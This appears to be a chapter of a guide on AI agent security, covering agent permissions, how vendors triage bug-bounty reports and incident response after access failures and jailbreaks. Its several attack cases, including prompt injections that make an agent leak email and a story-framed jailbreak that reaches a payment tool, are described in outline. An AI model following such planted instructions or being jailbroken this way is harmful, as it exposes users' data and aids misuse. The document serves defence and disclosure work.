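Haber recommends a human checkpoint before any privileged action, but this could be expensive. If the shop issues 2,000 refunds a day and an employee spends 30 seconds on each, the checks take nearly 17 hours of work a day. People who approve hundreds of harmless requests also tend to stop reading them. The shop would do better to have code reject refund requests for other people's orders and ask employees to review only unusual cases, such as very large refunds.

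### Permitted steps that do harm together

An agent can cause harm using only permitted calls. For example, an agent that can read customer records and send email can leak those records. Refund limits can be evaded in a similar way. ScopeGate's ceiling applies to each call separately, so if it is $50 per refund, an attacker might still get 40 refunds of $45 from different orders. A daily limit on each customer's total would stop this, but the shop has to think of it in advance.

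In *SoK*, a survey of agent security research, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed permissions cannot govern agents. For example, an agent permitted to read email might summarise meeting notes or look for password reset links. They also prove that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever attempt a forbidden action.

The proof is less damaging to per-call authorisation than it may sound, because the refund tool only has to reject a request for Ana's order when it arrives, not predict whether the agent will ever make one. Harmful combinations are harder to stop because the rules permit every step, so there is no single request to reject.

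Shi and colleagues propose that permissions should vary with how far the system can trust the agent at that moment. Their rule allows an action when

(T<sub>B</sub> × T<sub>I</sub>) / R ≥ θ.

T<sub>B</sub> is trust in the information the agent has read, T<sub>I</sub> is trust in its plan, R is the risk of the action, and θ is a threshold. The agent acts alone above the higher of two thresholds, asks the user between them, and stops below the lower one.

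Suppose the thresholds are 1 and 2, and sending an email has a risk of 0.3. An agent that has read only company documents might score 0.9 for both kinds of trust, which gives 2.7, so it sends the email. If it then reads a stranger's message and T<sub>B</sub> falls to 0.2, the result is 0.6 and the system blocks the email. These numbers are invented, and choosing good ones is the hard part, because the rule constantly interrupts the agent if they are too strict and stops few risky actions if they are too lenient.

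A cruder version, which needs no scores, requires an agent to get approval before sending anything out once it has read anything from an outsider. This might suit an assistant that mostly handles internal documents. A support agent reads strangers' messages and replies to them all day, so it would need approval for almost every reply. Haber's advice to separate reading from sending is also hard to follow literally here, but the shop can come close by letting the agent read only the records of the customer it is answering.

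## How companies sort reports of access failures and jailbreaks

When a researcher reports a fault in an AI product, the company has to decide what kind of problem it is. This decision, which security teams call triage, affects who works on the report, how soon, and whether the researcher gets paid. The right category is not always obvious. If an agent emails one customer's records to another, the researcher may call the fault a prompt injection or even a jailbreak, because that was the method. The company must then decide whether to sort the report by the method or by the result.

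### The rules at four companies

OpenAI runs two public bounties, one for security and one for safety. Under the safety bounty's rules, published in March (OpenAI, 2026), anything that lets users reach features, data or functions beyond their permissions belongs in the security bounty. The safety bounty covers problems that could do real harm but are not security vulnerabilities, such as ways to evade an account ban. Staff from both programmes sort the submissions and can move reports between the two.

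OpenAI's safety bounty does not cover jailbreaks. OpenAI's examples are jailbreaks that make a model use rude language or return information anyone could find with a search engine. The company may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix.

OpenAI's security bounty pays much more than its safety bounty, which Quinn says pays at most $7,500. Since November 2026, the security bounty has offered up to $30,000 for a critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The bonuses reward clear reports and researchers who keep submitting them. In spring 2025, OpenAI also offered temporary bonuses for access-control flaws, according to Neowin's *OpenAI has just increased its bug bounty rewards five-fold to $100,000*.

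Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets forbidden answers to many different questions. The programme focuses on biological threats. Researchers apply through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other organisations, and sign a confidentiality agreement. Reports of technical flaws, including misconfigured systems and ways to gain extra permissions, go through a separate security channel, and the jailbreak programme's page lists no payments for them.

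Google started a dedicated AI bug bounty program in October 2025. It excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, although Google still encourages people to report them. NDTV's *Google Is Offering Up To Rs 26 Lakh For Finding Bugs* lists access-control bypass among the flaws that qualify. Google pays up to $20,000 for the most serious flaws in products such as Search and Gemini. Particle News reports that flaws allowing theft of sensitive data earn up to $15,000, while access-control bypasses earn less than $5,000. The reward for an IDOR that exposes private chats would therefore depend on which of these two categories Google put it in.

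Microsoft rates security flaws in its AI systems as critical, important, moderate or low. It does not rate the severity of content problems and decides only whether they are in scope for investigation. To decide this, it considers how deep the model's answer went, whether the information was available elsewhere, and how the user interacted with the model. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* does not pay for content problems, even those in scope for investigation, but researchers can report them through the same website under the heading "AI derived harm".

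| Company | Access-control failure | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $30,000 if critical or $100,000 if exceptional, before bonuses | Nothing in the public bounties; $50,000 for a universal biological jailbreak in a private one |
| Anthropic | Goes to a separate security channel | Up to $35,000 for a universal biological jailbreak |
| Google | Under $5,000 for access-control bypass; up to $15,000 for theft of sensitive data | Nothing |
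| Microsoft (Copilot) | Up to $20,000 | Nothing |

These amounts are maximums. On Copilot, a low-quality report of a moderate-severity access-control flaw earns $500, and a report of a low-severity flaw earns nothing, however good it is.

A researcher can usually prove an access-control failure without reading a stranger's data, because a server that gives account B the chats of account A will probably expose everyone else's too. In late 2024, Microsoft's rules encouraged people to create a few test accounts and show that one could reach another's data, and prohibited them from opening anyone else's. Such a rule would have required Carroll and Curry to stop before viewing strangers' applications to McDonald's, but Paradox.ai had no reporting channel or testing rules at the time.

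### Prompt injection, sorted by its effect

Microsoft's severity table is the clearest example of sorting by result. The same kind of attack appears in it three times.

| What the prompt injection lets the attacker do | Severity |
|---|---|
| Take another user's data or perform privileged actions for them, with no action by the victim | Critical |
| The same, but the victim must do something, such as click a link | Important |
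| Influence the model's output | None listed |

The case of the job applicant who hides a line in a CV would go in the last row, and the case of the assistant that forwards private email to an outsider would go in one of the first two. The choice between those two may depend on whether the victim's request for an inbox summary counts as user interaction. Microsoft's example of user interaction is "one or more clicks", which doesn't quite describe a request typed for another purpose. A high-quality report on Copilot would earn $8,000 or $4,000, depending on the row.

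Microsoft does not pay for reports of prompt injections that affect only the attacker. The trick that made Millie do unrelated work would probably earn nothing under this rule, although INCIBE gave it a severity score of 8.7. The rule makes sense for protecting users, but it doesn't account for harm to the company.

Google probably decides whether to pay for a report based mainly on what the attack does, not on how the attacker manipulated the model. That would explain why prompt injections are out of scope, according to SecurityWeek, while a hidden instruction that unlocks a smart lock through Google Home qualifies, according to Particle News. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI products before October 2025, made this distinction explicit. They accepted prompt injections that the victim could not see and that changed the victim's account or property, but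 excluded jailbreaks in the researcher's own session.

OpenAI's safety bounty accepts prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak the victim's information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. Including leaks is a little odd, because they sound like a matter for the security bounty, which pays far more. One possible reason is that the agent is a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its own permissions. An agent that leaks an email, for example, had permission to read it, so no check in OpenAI's own code failed. Check Point's attack on ChatGPT used both a prompt injection and a badly restricted package store, so it seems to belong partly in each programme.

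The 50% requirement makes reports much easier to verify. If an attack works half the time, an engineer who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. If it works one time in a hundred, the engineer needs about 300 tries for a 95% chance, and after fifty failures still can't tell whether the report is wrong or they have just been unlucky.

OpenAI's requirement that an attack work at least half the time is less convincing as a measure of danger. An injection that works one time in ten falls short, but an attacker who sent it to 1,000 people's agents could expect to hijack about 100 of them. OpenAI also does not state how many tries a researcher must make. An attack that really works 40% of the time has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten tries, and so appearing to qualify. A threshold is reasonable for deciding what to pay, but closing a report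 of leaked email just because the attack worked only twice in ten tries would be a mistake.

How a company classifies a flaw can also change how much it pays for a report. In late 2024, Microsoft's award table for Copilot listed only three types of flaw, all specific to AI, with awards of up to $30,000 for each. One was inference manipulation, which includes prompt injection. Microsoft later added ordinary security flaws to the table, and it now pays at most $8,000 for inference manipulation.

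| Type of flaw in Copilot, if critical and well reported | Payment |
|---|---|
| Improper access control | $20,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 |
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 |

An injection that steals another user's chats might fit all three, and Microsoft pays the highest award a report qualifies for. The researcher therefore has good reason to look for a missing permission check behind the injection and to put it first in the report. This also helps the engineers, who can fix a missing check completely. Microsoft kept the same gap between access control and inference manipulation in an invitation-only bounty for the workplace version of Copilot in February and March 2026.

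### What other AI vendors accept

These four companies have unusually detailed rules. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They took the companies from lists that Gartner, a market research firm, keeps for nine product categories. For each company, they searched the main bounty platforms, the web, and a collection of security.txt files, in which websites publish contact details for security reports.

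They found no reporting channel, not even an email address, at 96 of the companies (36%). About 40% ran a bounty, and 16% accepted reports under a published policy but didn't pay for them. The remaining 21 companies gave only contact details.

Just 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and wrote a set of labels for them. Two of them labelled the same 100 passages independently and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The first author then labelled the rest. The policies contained 140 mentions of a particular kind of AI flaw, each either in or out of scope. These are the most relevant ones:

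| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Authentication | 2 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These acceptance rates are based on very small counts. Piao and colleagues describe access flaws as "almost universally accepted", but for authorisation flaws the rate comes from eight policies, or 3% of the companies. If one more policy had excluded these flaws, the rate would have fallen from 100% to 89%. The 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks comes from eleven mentions.

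Even so, the difference between authorisation and jailbreaking is probably real. Of the nineteen mentions of the two, eleven are acceptances. If those eleven were assigned at random, all eight mentions of authorisation would be acceptances only about once in 460 tries. This figure is rough because the same company may appear in both rows.

A company whose security policy does not mention AI flaws may still accept reports of them. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had no AI rules in its policy but fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. An ordinary bug bounty already covers a server that exposes other people's conversations, whether or not a chatbot wrote them. The eight policies therefore greatly understate how many companies would accept a report of an authorisation flaw. However, an ordinary security policy does not indicate how the company would treat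 a jailbreak.

The study's record of policy changes ends in August 2025, and some of its classifications are already out of date. For example, Piao and colleagues listed OpenAI among eight vendors that took AI-related reports through a separate, unpaid channel, but OpenAI has since opened its safety bounty, which pays for some of these reports.

### Why most companies exclude jailbreaks

Piao and colleagues also counted the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI flaws of any kind. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, and five cited poor reproducibility. Four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the flaw.

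OpenAI gave the last of these reasons when it opened its first bounty in 2023, saying that safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). Brown and Jaycox (2024), of Google, expanded on this in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, writing that a model may have an infinite number of possible jailbreaks and that blocking them all may be infeasible.

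Companies also struggle to decide whom to pay for jailbreaks, because they can't always tell whether two reports describe the same weakness. Google rewards the first person to report a bug. If two researchers find that McHire's server doesn't check who owns a record, they have found the same bug, because adding one check resolves both reports. But if one researcher gets a forbidden answer by asking for a play and another by asking for a poem in Welsh, they may have found one weakness or two, and the company can't settle the question by looking at the code. If it paid for both, it would soon be paying for many minor variations in form and language.

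The second problem is reproducibility. Brown and Jaycox report that Google sometimes cannot repeat the behaviour even from a well-written report with a clear video. Closely related models respond differently, later training can make a problem disappear and return, and the same model may answer the same question differently twice. Prompt injections are also hard to reproduce, so this difficulty alone cannot explain why companies pay for reports of injections but not of jailbreaks. OpenAI dealt with it for injections by setting a success threshold, and it could have done the same for jailbreaks.

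Google's remaining reason is that a jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who wrote it. This is a good reason to ignore most jailbreaks. Making a chatbot swear, for example, harms nobody. But an answer that only one person sees can still harm others. If it gives a workable method for making a pathogen, it could be used to harm people who have never used the chatbot.

Brown and Jaycox acknowledge that jailbreaks have real negative effects. In 2024 they planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to find ways to measure their impact and recognise duplicates. Google still left jailbreaks out of the bounty it opened the following October.

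### Jailbreaks that companies do pay for

For the most serious misuse, Anthropic and OpenAI avoid most of these difficulties by setting a test and paying people who pass it, instead of asking researchers for any jailbreak they can find.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened for applications in April 2026, offered $25,000 to the first researcher to find one prompt that got the model to answer all five biological safety questions. The prompt had to work from a clean chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000.

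OpenAI tests jailbreaks against a fixed set of questions whose answers it considers dangerous, which gives it a measure of impact. Each attack starts from a clean chat, so it is easier to repeat because there is no long earlier conversation to reconstruct. Only the first complete success wins the full prize, so OpenAI does not have to decide whether two jailbreaks, such as a play and a Welsh poem, use the same trick. Anthropic also gives accepted researchers a set of harmful questions, and it uses an internal grading scale to pay more for detailed and accurate answers.

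OpenAI's $50,000 payment is more than the $30,000 base maximum for an ordinary critical vulnerability in ChatGPT. Anthropic has raised its maximum from the $15,000 that *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced for an earlier round, in which the company invited researchers to attack safeguards it had not yet deployed. Companies evidently think some jailbreaks matter, even though they exclude ordinary ones.

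A jailbreak has no single bug to repair, so the company can only make the attack succeed less often. In 2026, a jailbreak of Anthropic's models prompted US export controls. The new classifier in Fable 5 blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). This is a large improvement, so it is too pessimistic to say that jailbreaks "cannot be fixed". But 99% would not be enough for an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), because the remaining 1% of attempts would still expose other people's conversations.

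These programmes cover very little of what people call jailbreaking. For example, a researcher who finds a reliable way to get a model to give instructions for fraud cannot collect either biological prize. Contests fill some of the gap. The security company Gray Swan is offering $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

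Participants must also accept more secrecy than in a normal bounty. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings. Anthropic's covers even resolved jailbreaks, unless the company permits publication. Google's staff, however, describe their general approach as "we buy bugs, not silence". Secrecy is easier to defend for a biological jailbreak than for a repaired IDOR, because a reworded version of the jailbreak may still work, perhaps on another company's model. But it also prevents outsiders from judging how serious the findings were or how well the company responded.

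### Whether AI flaws need rules of their own

Piao and colleagues describe two views of how to sort these reports. On the first, a vulnerability is a violation of a security property, such as the rule that only Ana may read Ana's messages. The method doesn't matter, so a company that would pay for a SQL injection that leaks customer data should also pay for a prompt injection that leaks the same data, and its policy already covers both.

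The study's counts fit this view fairly well. Vendors accepted 29 of the 32 flaws that they defined by the property at stake, such as data access or system integrity. They were less consistent about flaws defined by a technique, and least consistent about outputs such as hallucinations. Piao and colleagues compare a model that produces such outputs to a spell-checker, which nobody expects to refuse to correct an abusive letter's grammar. The comparison is reasonable for a rude poem, but it fails for dangerous biology because a spell-checker does not give the writer knowledge he lacked.

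The second view is that AI flaws differ enough from ordinary software bugs to need their own policies. A software engineer can repair a missing ownership check but may be unable to fix a model's tendency to follow instructions planted in text, which may require a different team to retrain the model. Researchers also need to know how many successes count as a reproduction and whether a reworded attack is a new finding. Ordinary bug bounty rules do not cover these questions because ordinary bugs rarely raise them.

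Policies that mention AI tend to be more complete. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of them offered some protection from legal action to researchers who follow the rules, compared with 18% of policies that don't mention AI. Companies with experienced security teams are probably more likely both to write AI rules and to have more complete policies, so this difference doesn't show that adding AI rules improves a policy.

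The university chatbot shows what can go wrong when a company sorts by method. Suppose it receives four reports:

| Report | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changing 5012 to 5011 opens another student's chat | IDOR | Access-control failure |
| A story about a wizard gets the model to write an insulting poem | Jailbreak | Forbidden content |
| A story about a wizard gets the model to look up Ben's tuition payments | Jailbreak | Access-control failure |
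| Text hidden in a shared file makes Ana's assistant send her chats to a stranger | Prompt injection | Access-control failure |

The third report is the most likely to be mishandled. The actual fault is in the payment tool, which doesn't check authorisation on each call. But a busy employee who sees a wizard and the word "jailbreak" may close the report as out of scope, or pass it to the people who train the model, who might then train it to refuse prompts about wizards.

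The first view therefore seems right for the first decision about a report. The company should ask whether anyone reached data or functions they had no right to, and if so, treat the report as a security matter, whatever the researcher called it. Special rules are more useful later, when deciding what evidence to require when the system is unpredictable. They are also needed for forbidden content that could do serious harm, because a product can produce it without any of its security properties failing. Microsoft's classification is close to this arrangement. Its weakness is that content problems are only in or out of scope, so an offensive joke and instructions for a nerve agent could both be "in scope" with nothing to show which is more urgent.

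Public incidents are a reason to take content problems seriously. Piao and colleagues linked 320 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, to vendors in their study. About 41% involved discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, but only 5% of vendors accepted such problems as vulnerabilities. The database relies heavily on news reports. A chatbot insulting someone is newsworthy, but a company may repair an access-control failure without telling anybody, so the 41% is a poor guide to how much harm each kind of problem does. Piao and colleagues ask vendors to watch for trends and give people a way to report this content, but not to include all of it in their bounties.

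### When the model belongs to another company

Many AI products run on another company's model, so a researcher may not know which company to notify. Microsoft asks people to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, but a Copilot user cannot easily tell whether a strange result comes from the model or from Microsoft's software around it. The result itself can help identify the source. For example, if one user's request returns another user's file, the fault is almost certainly in the product, because the model can reveal only what the product gave it or what it learned in training.

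Some reports involve a third party, the customer who built the agent. Microsoft's workplace bounty excluded vulnerabilities in user-created agents with an insecure design. If the online shop had built its refund agent on Copilot, the shop would have been responsible for Ben's $80. That is fair for the missing ownership check, since only the shop knows which order belongs to which customer. But the researcher then has to find someone at the shop who will read the report, and many businesses that use AI have never published an address for such reports.

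Piao and colleagues found that more than a third of companies that sell AI products had no reporting channel. Their count excluded businesses that only install a chatbot on their website. They recommend that companies without a channel at least publish an email address for bug reports. They also want application vendors either to forward reports about the underlying model or to disclose which AI services their products depend on, so that researchers can contact the provider directly.

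## Containing, fixing and investigating an incident

Once a company has accepted a report, it has to stop the harm, repair the fault and find out what happened. Security teams call this incident response, and most of its routines are older than chatbots. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, adapted them to AI in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), and Microsoft published its own guidance in 2026.

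Suppose the university chatbot has two incidents in one week. A student discovers that changing the number 5012 to 5011 opens someone else's conversation. Another student writes a story that gets the model to explain how to make a dangerous chemical.

| Stage | Access failure | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | An outsider reports it, or one account opens many strangers' records | A classifier flags an answer, or a user reports one |
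| Containment | Close the faulty route and revoke exposed credentials | Block the known wording and restrict accounts or features |
| Repair | Add the missing check and search for the same fault elsewhere | Retrain the classifiers or the model |
| Verification | Repeat the forbidden request on every route | Make many varied attempts and keep watching |
| Investigation | Find out whose data the requests reached | Judge how much the answers could help someone do harm |
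| Review | Ask why nobody noticed that the check was missing | Ask why the safeguards let the request through |

### Noticing the problem

An access failure rarely triggers an alert, because the server logs each request as an ordinary success. A monitoring program can look for an account that opens thousands of records in sequence, but it would probably miss someone who opens only one. Someone also has to read the alerts. In the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, which CoSAI recounts, an intruder copied the personal data of more than 106 million people. The bank had logs of the intrusion but learned of it from an outsider.

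Jailbreaks leave other traces, which Microsoft lists as unusual patterns in the model's output, bursts of user reports and shifts in classifier confidence. A company that does not monitor these may first hear about a jailbreak on social media. Microsoft also warns that a gap in a safety classifier can produce thousands of harmful answers before a person reviews the first. It contrasts this with leaking a single record, but a script can copy records through an IDOR just as fast.

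### The first hour

The university can contain the first incident by switching off the part of the server that opens old conversations, while still letting students start new ones. It should then revoke any credentials that the fault exposed. McHire's faulty responses included working login tokens for applicants, so closing the route would not have stopped anyone who had already collected tokens from using them. Changing the password of the student who found the fault would not help, because any other student's login could be used to exploit it.

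For problems with a model's behaviour, Microsoft uses three stages:

1. In the first hour, staff block inputs known to cause the problem, apply filters and restrict access.
2. Over the next 24 hours, they use automated analysis to find related inputs and extend the blocks to those.
3. Over the following days or weeks, they update the classifiers, the model or the system around it.

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* also recommends that staff have at least one containment measure they can carry out within 60 minutes, before anyone knows the cause. A filter for the student's exact story would meet this standard, but another student could get around it by rewriting the story. Microsoft calls lists of blocked inputs "a losing proposition as a permanent solution". Suspending the accounts that used the story, or limiting how often anyone may retry after a refusal, helps by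 reducing the number of attempts.

The university can close its own route, but it cannot retrain another organisation's model. CoSAI makes the model's provider responsible for the model's robustness and basic safeguards, and the organisation using it responsible for prompts, application filters and incident detection. The university therefore handles the first two stages largely by itself and depends on its supplier for much of the third.

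CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment, while Microsoft recommends stopping the harm first and investigating in parallel. Microsoft's order is better for most access failures because each minute the access route stays open may expose another conversation, and closing it doesn't erase the server's logs.

It makes sense to copy evidence before containing an incident when containment would destroy it. For chatbots that remember earlier conversations, CoSAI's containment measures include resetting the memory and purging the history, which may contain the only copy of an attacker's text. The team can often contain the incident immediately and still keep the evidence by disconnecting the memory from users without deleting it.

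### Repairing the fault

The ownership check is only a line or two of code, but finding every place that needs it takes longer. Two flaws in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, show this. The first, CVE-2025-3248, was in a part of the server that validated code without requiring a login, and the developers added a login requirement. NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes a second way for a stranger to run code on the server. Langflow lets people publish workflows that anyone can run without an account. The route for running them also accepted a replacement workflow from the visitor, and the server ran any code in that replacement.

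The finder explains on HackerNoon that requiring a login would not work here because it would break public workflows for everyone. Instead, the server has to stop accepting workflows from visitors and run only the stored ones.

An engineer who searched in 2025 for routes without a login might have found this one and left it alone, because the developers had deliberately made it public. It is more reliable to start from the dangerous operation, in this case running code, and trace every path to it. At the university, an engineer would list everything that fetches a conversation from the database, including exports, search and the model's tools.

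The best-documented repair of a jailbreak is Anthropic's work on Fable 5, with a timeline given in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

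On 12 June, after learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic trained the classifier that now blocks the technique almost every time. Each blocked request goes to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice.

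The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Anthropic accepts some of this deliberately, setting its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them reaches only low-risk help. Anthropic doesn't say how much false alarms have increased, but even a small increase affects many people. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack and a new classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would stop at most 100 attacks and block about 5,000 more harmless requests.

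Blocking some legitimate requests is reasonable when the safeguard prevents instructions that could kill people, but not when it only prevents rude poems. The company also has to keep adjusting how much it blocks. In a later post about Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic said it wanted to give medical researchers more access through better classifiers and a programme for trusted users. Checking that a conversation belongs to the student requesting it doesn't require this compromise, because students can still open their own conversations.

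### Testing the repair

If students can open, continue, export or delete a conversation, an engineer can try each action as the owner, as another student and as a visitor who has not logged in. The owner's four requests should succeed and the other eight should fail. Running each test once is usually enough, because the code compares the same two values each time. The engineer should also check that every server is running the new code. If one in twenty still has the old version, a single test has a 95% chance of missing it.

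The twelve tests cover only the routes that the engineer thought of. If a tool can also fetch conversations without an access check, all twelve will pass while the fault remains. When an access-control fix fails, it is usually for this reason.

A jailbreak defence needs many more attempts. Suppose the university makes 300 and the chatbot blocks them all. If the defence really failed 1% of the time, the chance of such a clean run would be

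0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 4.9%.

At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out a failure rate above about 1%, but not one just below it. At 1%, an attacker with 100 independent tries would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63%.

As a rule of thumb, the highest failure rate still plausible is 3 divided by the number of attempts, so a longer test gives a tighter limit.

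| Attempts, all blocked | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

These figures are upper limits, and the real failure rate may be far lower. But they apply only if the test resembles what attackers will do, and 300 versions of the student's story reveal little about a completely different trick. Real attempts also aren't independent. Someone who pastes the same failed message 100 times may fail every time, while someone who learns from each refusal may have a better than 63% chance of succeeding. Limiting retries helps in both cases. With ten independent tries instead of 100, the attacker's chance falls to about 10%.

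Models released in November 2026 still have failure rates in this range. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts would be about 51% for Astra and 95% for Neon.

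No finite test can show that a defence always works, so some testers measure how much it costs to break. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions. It broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, expects jailbreaks to persist but thinks developers can make them much harder. After a repair, a company could likewise report how much more an attack costs.

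Microsoft recommends that a company monitor the system after each stage of the repair, keep testing it under varied conditions, and set the criteria for closing the incident in advance. The university might decide to close the jailbreak incident after two weeks with 3,000 blocked attempts and no confirmed successful ones. These numbers are arbitrary, but choosing them beforehand makes it harder to close the incident just because everyone is tired of it.

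Some access-control fixes need the same statistical testing as fixes to a model's behavior. If a connection-pool bug like ChatGPT's in 2023 sent one reply in 100,000 to the wrong person, engineers would need about 300,000 requests without an error to rule out that rate at 95% confidence. But once they know that cancelled requests cause the mix-up, they can test the fix faster by cancelling one on purpose and checking who gets the next reply. They can't fully test for a model's forbidden answers this way, because nobody can list all the conditions that produce them.

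### Whose data, and what help

To find out whose conversations other students opened, the university searches its logs from the day the fault appeared, not from the day of the report. If the log records the owner of each returned conversation, the search is short:

```
select requester, returned_owner, conversation_id, time
from access_log
where action in ('open', 'continue', 'export', 'delete')
  and result = 'ok'
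  and time >= date_fault_appeared
  and (requester is null or requester <> returned_owner);
```

The university then removes legitimate cases, such as shared conversations and the finder's test accounts. The rest is its list of affected people.

Microsoft (2026) recommends a similar order in its playbook for investigating Microsoft 365 Copilot and Azure AI services. Investigators first establish who used the system, when, and which services were involved. They then work out what data the system accessed, and only after that interpret alerts such as a suspected prompt injection. They also check what data each agent had permission to read and whether the agent used that permission as expected. Checking how the permission was used matters because a confused deputy misuses permission it legitimately has.

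A jailbreak has no list of affected people, so investigators read the answers and judge what someone could do with them. In a post on AI jailbreaks, Microsoft (2024) argued that severity should depend on the consequences of the whole event, not on the jailbreak itself. A harmful answer shown to one user is a limited incident, but it becomes more severe if the system takes automated actions or other people can see the content.

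This is the same sound principle as sorting reports by their result. But Microsoft's example has the same weakness as Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks, since an answer that only one person sees can still harm others. The company may also have to decide how urgently to respond months before it knows the consequences.

Anthropic estimated what the jailbreak added by giving the tasks in Amazon's report to less capable models. Many of these models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had not exposed any ability unique to its strongest models.

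This is good evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about what other people may have obtained, and Anthropic doesn't say how many users tried the technique before the new classifier was ready. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in a low rating while its models were offline. According to Anthropic, US government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't tell us about earlier use of the technique.

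Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with industry partners, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Assessors score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of task it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could learn it

If the first score is zero, the rating is CJS-0 whatever the other scores are. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same output today would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. Assessors may raise the calculated level if it understates the danger, but may not lower it.

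The rating can also rise after the repair has begun. A technique scores zero for how easily an attacker could learn it while a trusted researcher keeps it secret, and the maximum once it is public. A company that has put off a repair should therefore rescore the jailbreak if the technique leaks.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, finds that developers listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of their findings, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. A common scale would help with the disputes over severity, but it would settle few of them if only the developer could apply it.

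### Keeping the logs that investigators need

CoSAI lists the fields an AI system should record. The most relevant here are:

| Log field | Use after an access failure | Use after a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Time and session ID | Reconstruct the order of events | Reconstruct the order of events |
| Identity of the user or program | Find out who received the data | Find the accounts that used the technique |
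| Documents retrieved | Find out which records reached the model | Check whether a document contained planted text |
| Tool calls | Find out what an agent read, changed or sent | Check whether an answer led to an action |
| Prompt and reply | Check what the reply disclosed | Judge what help the model gave |
| Model name and version | Seldom needed | Repeat the attempt on the same model |

CoSAI also recommends saving the system prompt and other settings. A model may respond differently if given the same prompt again, so investigators need the original reply.

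The list has no field for the owner of a retrieved document. An investigator who looks up the owner later may find the wrong one if ownership has since changed, as it could after the Chainlit takeovers.

TechInformed reports that Microsoft's playbook flags agents that people can use without logging in, because investigators may be unable to trace the activity to a named person.

Most access investigations can begin without the text of anyone's conversation, because investigators can tell who accessed what from the logged time, requester, record and owner. Investigating a jailbreak requires the text, so the university would have to keep students' questions about their health, debts and families in case someone later discovers a jailbreak. That archive would be more private data to protect, and 302.ai's open bucket contained this kind of log.

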